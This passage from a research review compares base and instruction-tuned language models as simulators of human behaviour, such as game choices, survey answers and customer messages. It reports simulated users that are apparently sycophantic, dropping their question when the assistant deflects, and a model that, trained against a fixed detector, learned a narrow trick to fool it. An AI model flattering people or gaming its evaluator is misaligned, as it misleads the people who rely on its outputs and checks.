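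This explanation fits bargaining less well than persuasion and the matrix games, because accepting an offer ends a bargaining game, so a player's earlier decisions must all have been refusals. Yet base models did extremely well in bargaining. Hiding the participant's past choices while leaving the offers visible would help separate the two explanations. The researchers tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few pairs passed their filters for a comparison, and they list the cause of the base models' advantage as an open question.

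The evidence for the first-round reversal is also weaker than it looks. Tuned models clearly win in bargaining, but the other results, 30 to 23 and 39 to 33, could be due to chance even if all the pairs were independent, and they aren't, because 32 of the 120 are Qwen models.

### Where tuned models come out ahead

Post-training made models' similarity judgments more like people's. Studdiford and colleagues used these judgments to build a map of concepts for each model, then compared it with a map based on human judgments. Instruction tuning predicted a good match between the two maps better than any other property they examined, including model size. The result held for 213 emotion words, which are closer to social language than object names.

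That result comes from unmatched groups of models, but the researchers also followed a few models from the OLMo, Llama and Instella families through post-training. These models matched people more closely after SFT, and more closely still after DPO, but changed little after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Because they followed so few models, the researchers treat this as an observation rather than a firm result.

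Unlike in the games, a model gains nothing here by reproducing people's disagreements, because the human map combines judgments from more than 12,000 people and represents what they have in common. A base model that sometimes doesn't answer the question will also produce a noisier map, even if it represents the concepts equally well.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scored models on how well they predicted the full distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and tuning lowered the score on the most divisive questions.

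The turning point was a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (people are evenly divided). For a question with two options, that is a split of about 76 to 24. The invented split of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent over four answers about a friend's poem has a normalised entropy of 0.82. If questions about feedback on poems behave like the questions in these datasets, tuning would make little difference to how well a model predicts people's answers.

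Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably by making models better at following the task, and subtracted 1.7 points by making their answers more concentrated. Overall, the larger tuned models beat their base versions, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 13.3 to 27.6. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.6 and Centaur only 8.5, though both did better than their base model.

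The way they questioned the models explains much of the conflict with Binz and colleagues. They read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30 per cent for option A and 70 for option B, because tuned models did much better that way. A tuned model can evidently state how opinions are distributed without reproducing that distribution in its own answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls the first ability estimation and the second emulation.

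Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, showed that the same tuned model can describe how people's answers vary better than it can reproduce that variation. When they repeatedly gave a tuned model the same persona and survey question, it returned the same answer every time on more than half of the questions. Asking the model once to describe how people would answer produced less than half the error of adding up the answers of many personas. In every model family they could compare, the tuned model was worse than its base model at producing varied answers, and the gap widened with each stage of post-training.

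*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) traces the loss in the Tülu models to SFT. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, SFT removed about half of the spread in the answers while raising accuracy by less than one percentage point. Preference training then restored a little of the spread, contrary to the pattern that Jang and colleagues report. This increase is unexpected because the objective of preference training favours the highest-scoring answer. SFT may narrow the spread because its data usually contains only one answer per request, so the model learns to give only one.

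### Approval as an explanation of politeness

If tuned models expect people to speak in ways that others approve of, they should predict polite speech well when people follow the norm and badly when people are blunter, ruder or more dishonest than the norm allows. Some of the evidence on politeness fits this prediction. Tuning brought models closer to people's answers when Ann had to be both truthful and kind. Those answers may reflect the norm more than actual behaviour, because Yoon and colleagues' participants only predicted her words. Tuning also removed much of the vocabulary of blunt condemnation, which people use but few would recommend.

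Other results fit poorly with the account that post-training moves models towards approved behaviour. When Ann only wants to inform, people often choose "It was bad", so post-training should make models less like people here. By the usual correlation, it did for Mixtral, but the large Llama and Qwen models became more like people. Bluntness may be approved when the speaker only wants to inform, but without a separate measure of approval, assuming so would let the account fit almost any result.

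Raters judge an assistant's replies, so a tuned model may learn how people want an assistant to answer, which differs from how they want a friend to answer. This could explain why preference training made models ask fewer follow-up questions, even though hardly anyone would object to a friend who asks a distressed person how they are coping.

The timing of the changes is also a problem for the account. Comforting and indirect language rose mostly during SFT, before any reward for preferred answers, so the argument from the reward objective doesn't apply to that stage. This doesn't rule out the general idea, because SFT examples are also answers that somebody approved of. A long history doesn't always favour base models either. In everyday and film dialogues, tuned models were usually closer than base models to people's rate of reusing a partner's words.

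A direct test would need two sets of human responses to the same bad poem, one recording what people told a friend and the other what they thought a person should say. If Shapira and colleagues are right, a base model should match the first set better, and its tuned version should match the second better. None of the studies of polite feedback collected both sets.

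## Playing the customer

Before a company lets an assistant change flights or handle refunds, it can test the assistant with simulated customers. The simulated customer is usually another tuned model, with a prompt that describes the person and what they want. These tests also show whether a tuned model can stop being courteous when its role requires it, since few customers whose parcel is weeks late write as politely as an assistant.

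### Complaints on a shopping platform

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real ones on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, follows 200 users over three months and 2.12 million interactions, including messages to customer service. Each of 11 tuned models read a user's profile, earlier behaviour and the conversation so far, then wrote the user's next message. A language model scored real and simulated messages from 0 to 4 on five scales:

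| Scale | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness markers | No polite expressions | Many thanks, apologies and courteous phrases |
| Hedging | Direct commands | Many softeners, such as "would it be possible" |
| Blame avoidance | Strong accusations | No blame at all |
| Emotional control | An outburst, with insults or many exclamation marks | Complete calm |
| Face-saving | Commanding or oppressive wording | Clear consideration for the other person |

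The simulated customers scored higher than the real ones on all five scales. Chen and colleagues single out politeness markers, hedging and face-saving, but their discussion gives no figures for the individual gaps. The five results are not independent, because the scales overlap. "Could you please check?" raises the scores for politeness markers and hedging, and probably for face-saving. Word counts show a similar difference. Real customers often used words like "refund", "fake" and "hurry up" (in translation), while the models favoured "could you", "please" and "may I ask".

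One customer, a woman in her forties, had complained that a shop had not sent her electric comb, and had threatened to have Kuaishou fine the shop. When an agent greeted her, she gave the date she had been waiting since and wrote "your electric comb still has not been shipped?" Playing the same customer, Gemini 3 Flash apologized to the agent while making the complaint, writing "Sorry, why hasn't it been shipped yet?"

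The other ten models did not have this problem, and all of them mentioned a complaint, a report or a fine. Claude Sonnet 4 called the business a scam shop, and GPT-4o asked whether the staff were "pretending to be deaf". The real customer's message contained no threats or insults. Chen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to play dissatisfied users. That seems too strong for a case like this, where the customer had already set a hostile tone. One example can't outweigh the averages, but it suggests that courtesy is a default that an angry conversation can override.

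The method may also explain some of the average gap. The models answered at a temperature of 0.1 and had to give the *most likely* next message, which favours typical messages over extreme ones. But the researchers removed hate speech and other harmful content from the human data, so real customers may be ruder than the benchmark shows.

### How large the gap is

τ-bench tests an assistant by having it serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. Two studies replaced the simulated customers with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2 per cent of simulated customers' turns contained words such as "please" and "thank you", compared with 19.9 per cent of people's turns. The assistant also used such words more often with simulated customers (52.0 per cent) than with people (41.1 per cent), as one would expect if assistants adapt to the other speaker. A test with an overly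 polite simulated customer may therefore make the assistant look more polite than it will be with real customers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They scored each feature of behaviour from 0 to 100, using the match formula that Blevins and colleagues applied to length and function words. The two rates of polite words from *Lost in Simulation* would give a match of 67. For communication style, which combines politeness with features such as wordiness and punctuation, separate groups of people scored 87 on average, Qwen3 235B scored 61 and GPT-4o scored 32. The formula ignores direction, so a simulator that was too rude could score as badly as one that was too polite. Zhou and colleagues separately report that the simulators were too cooperative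 and that, when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting.

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were paid and had invented bookings, so they had less reason to get angry than someone who has lost real money. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be larger than it appears on τ-bench.

These results all compare tuned models with people. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the models' courtesy to alignment training, but they tested no base models. The models could also have learned it from polite service conversations in their pretraining text. Researchers could test this by scoring a base model's continuations of the same Kuaishou conversations on the same five scales.

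### Training a model on the user's side

The best evidence from matched pairs comes from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on about 344,000 ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection to write the user's turns instead of the assistant's. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, without the details, so that the trained model could be given a goal. The model also learned to produce a special token when the user would end the conversation.

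They did this starting from both the base and the tuned versions of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Both versions got the same user training, so any difference in their results should come from the tuned version's earlier post-training. The table gives percentages, except for the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's endings that were right with the share of real endings it caught.

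| Measure | People | 1B, tuned start | 1B, base start | 8B, tuned start | 8B, base start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, according to a detector | 90.2 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 80.2 |
| Variety of words in first messages | 94.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 1.7 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Leaves when the real user left (F1) | – | 45.2 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.5 |
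| Keeps to its goal when the assistant changes the subject | – | 98.0 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 94.7 |

On the first four measures, starting from the base model produced a more human-like simulated user at both sizes. The difference was largest on Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how likely it is that a human wrote a text. Even after training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations, the models that started as assistants still wrote noticeably more like machines.

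The last row shows the opposite pattern. In this test, a user asks a question such as who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it isn't sure and offers to talk about unusual instruments instead. When only prompted to play the user, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept to its question 78 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 71 per cent. Naous and colleagues suspect that the models dropped the question in the other cases because of sycophancy. After training on users' messages, models that started from an instruction-tuned version kept to their question slightly *more* often than those that started from a base version. If sycophancy was the cause, this training removed it, and it was easier to remove than the assistant's style.

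The base models had no such advantage without user training. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token that real users wrote, so lower is better. On the PRISM conversations, with the goal in the prompt, the 8B base model scored 40.9 and its tuned version 36.3. The 1B base model scored 53.5 and its tuned version 20.8. The tuned version did better in all eight comparisons, which covered both model sizes, two collections of conversations, and prompts with and without the goal.

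This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that base models predict people better. The format may explain the difference, because a base model has little experience of chat transcripts in which an instruction describes the user's goal. User training removes that disadvantage. It lowered the 8B base model's perplexity on PRISM to 7.4 with the goal and 14.9 without it, while the model that started from an instruction-tuned version only got down to 27.3.

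Naous and colleagues did not measure politeness. Pangram responds to everything that distinguishes a user's message from an assistant's, including length and punctuation, and a very courteous person would still pass as human. The matched pairs therefore show that post-training leaves a lasting assistant-like style, but not how much of that style is courtesy.

### What happens to the assistant

A more lifelike user may also be harder to help. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks with three simulated users. One of these, UserLM-8B (the 8B model trained from a base model), held ten conversations about each task. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 57.4 per cent with UserLM-8B.

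Naous and colleagues call the lowest score the more realistic one, but part of the drop may come from flaws in the simulator. UserLM-8B left out about a quarter of the information the assistant needed, compared with about 15 per cent for the other two simulators. It also often added demands that were not in the task. The researchers had to discard its messages of more than 25 words and stop it from ending conversations early. No people attempted the same tasks, so nobody knows which score is closest to the one real users would produce.

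On τ-bench, where people did take part, GPT-4o prompted to play the customer matched people more closely than UserLM-8B did. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared how often the assistant serving the customer succeeded with simulated and with human customers. The success rates differed by an average of about 14 percentage points for UserLM-8B and 10 for GPT-4o, while those for different groups of people differed by about 8. UserLM-8B's communication style was also no closer to people's than GPT-4o's (31 against 32). However, UserLM-8B was trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, whereas τ-bench gives the customer a detailed script, so the test may mainly show that this training did not carry over.

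### UserLM-2.0

In October 2026 the same group at Microsoft Research, with a colleague at Cornell, released a successor meant to follow a script while keeping its human manner. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, first trained a model on users' turns, as before, and then used reinforcement learning. One reward was for conveying the whole task, and another was for fooling a small detector trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a model trained against a fixed one soon learned a narrow trick that worked on it.

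Gul and colleagues compared the result with current assistants prompted to play the user. A conversation counted as natural if at least one of three detectors rated the user as more likely to be real than simulated. To be valid, it also had to convey at least 80 per cent of the task, end properly and avoid basic faults such as repetition.

| Simulated user | Natural | Valid | Words per point conveyed |
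|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 2.1% | 0.3% | 127 |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 4.9% | 4.0% | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 10.2% | 6.7% | 83 |
| UserLM-8B | 50.2% | 13.0% | 204 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 71.8% | 46.2% | 59 |
| Real users | 100% | 80.2% | 34 |

The prompted assistants of 2026 can thus still be distinguished from real users in nearly every conversation. UserLM-2.0 does far better, but the threshold for passing as a real user is lenient. A detector trained on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave them an average probability of 9 per cent of being real, compared with 96 per cent for real users' conversations.

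UserLM-2.0 started from a tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so a simulated user evidently doesn't need to start from a base model to be fairly natural. This doesn't overturn the earlier matched comparison, because UserLM-2.0 used different training data and a different method, and Gul and colleagues did not repeat the training from a base model. They also did not measure politeness.

### Asking for a rude customer

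Telling a model to be curt seems to be only a partial substitute for this training. The prompts in these studies already asked for something close to it. Chen and colleagues told the models to write what a real user would say, with that user's style and current emotions. Naous and colleagues asked for short messages and occasional typos, but Pangram still gave the prompted models' messages no more than a 3 per cent chance of being human. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling simulated customers to limit their politeness partly closed the gap between the assistant's success rates with them and with people, mainly for the groups of people where the gap had been large.

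Personas help somewhat more here than they did in psychology experiments, where details about the participant hardly improved predictions. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, then tested the assistants on requests from real people. The table shows how many items each assistant satisfied on a checklist for good answers.

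| Simulated user during training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Prompted to play a user | 53.6% |
| Prompted with personas such as "Be Impatient" | 57.7% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% |

Personas closed about half of the gap between a plain prompt and training on real messages. Larger role-playing models did not close the rest. The 283 people who tried the assistants preferred the one trained against the plain role-player to the original 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained against the learned user to the original 58 per cent of the time. Every simulator in this study began as a tuned model, so the advantage comes from the human data and not from avoiding post-training. The result also concerns how useful a simulated user is for training, not how well it imitates rudeness.

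Making simulated customers ruder would fix only one of their faults. *TRACER* (2026) lists the reasons why they are judged non-human. Of those played by Gemini and Doubao models, 78 to 87 per cent gave too much information at once, and their messages often lacked the typos and unfinished sentences of real ones.

A general instruction to be difficult could also make a simulated user object at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined conversations in which a user had stated an opinion and the assistant either challenged or endorsed it. How often the main GPT simulator pushed back differed far less between the two cases than it did for real users, and the simulator tended to repeat its request instead. Two Claude simulators and a second GPT simulator came closer to real users. The main simulator's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was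 wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Examples from real users did not help, but a prompt that limited what the simulated user knew restored the missing reaction to being challenged, so the problem in that case was the simulator's knowledge rather than its politeness.
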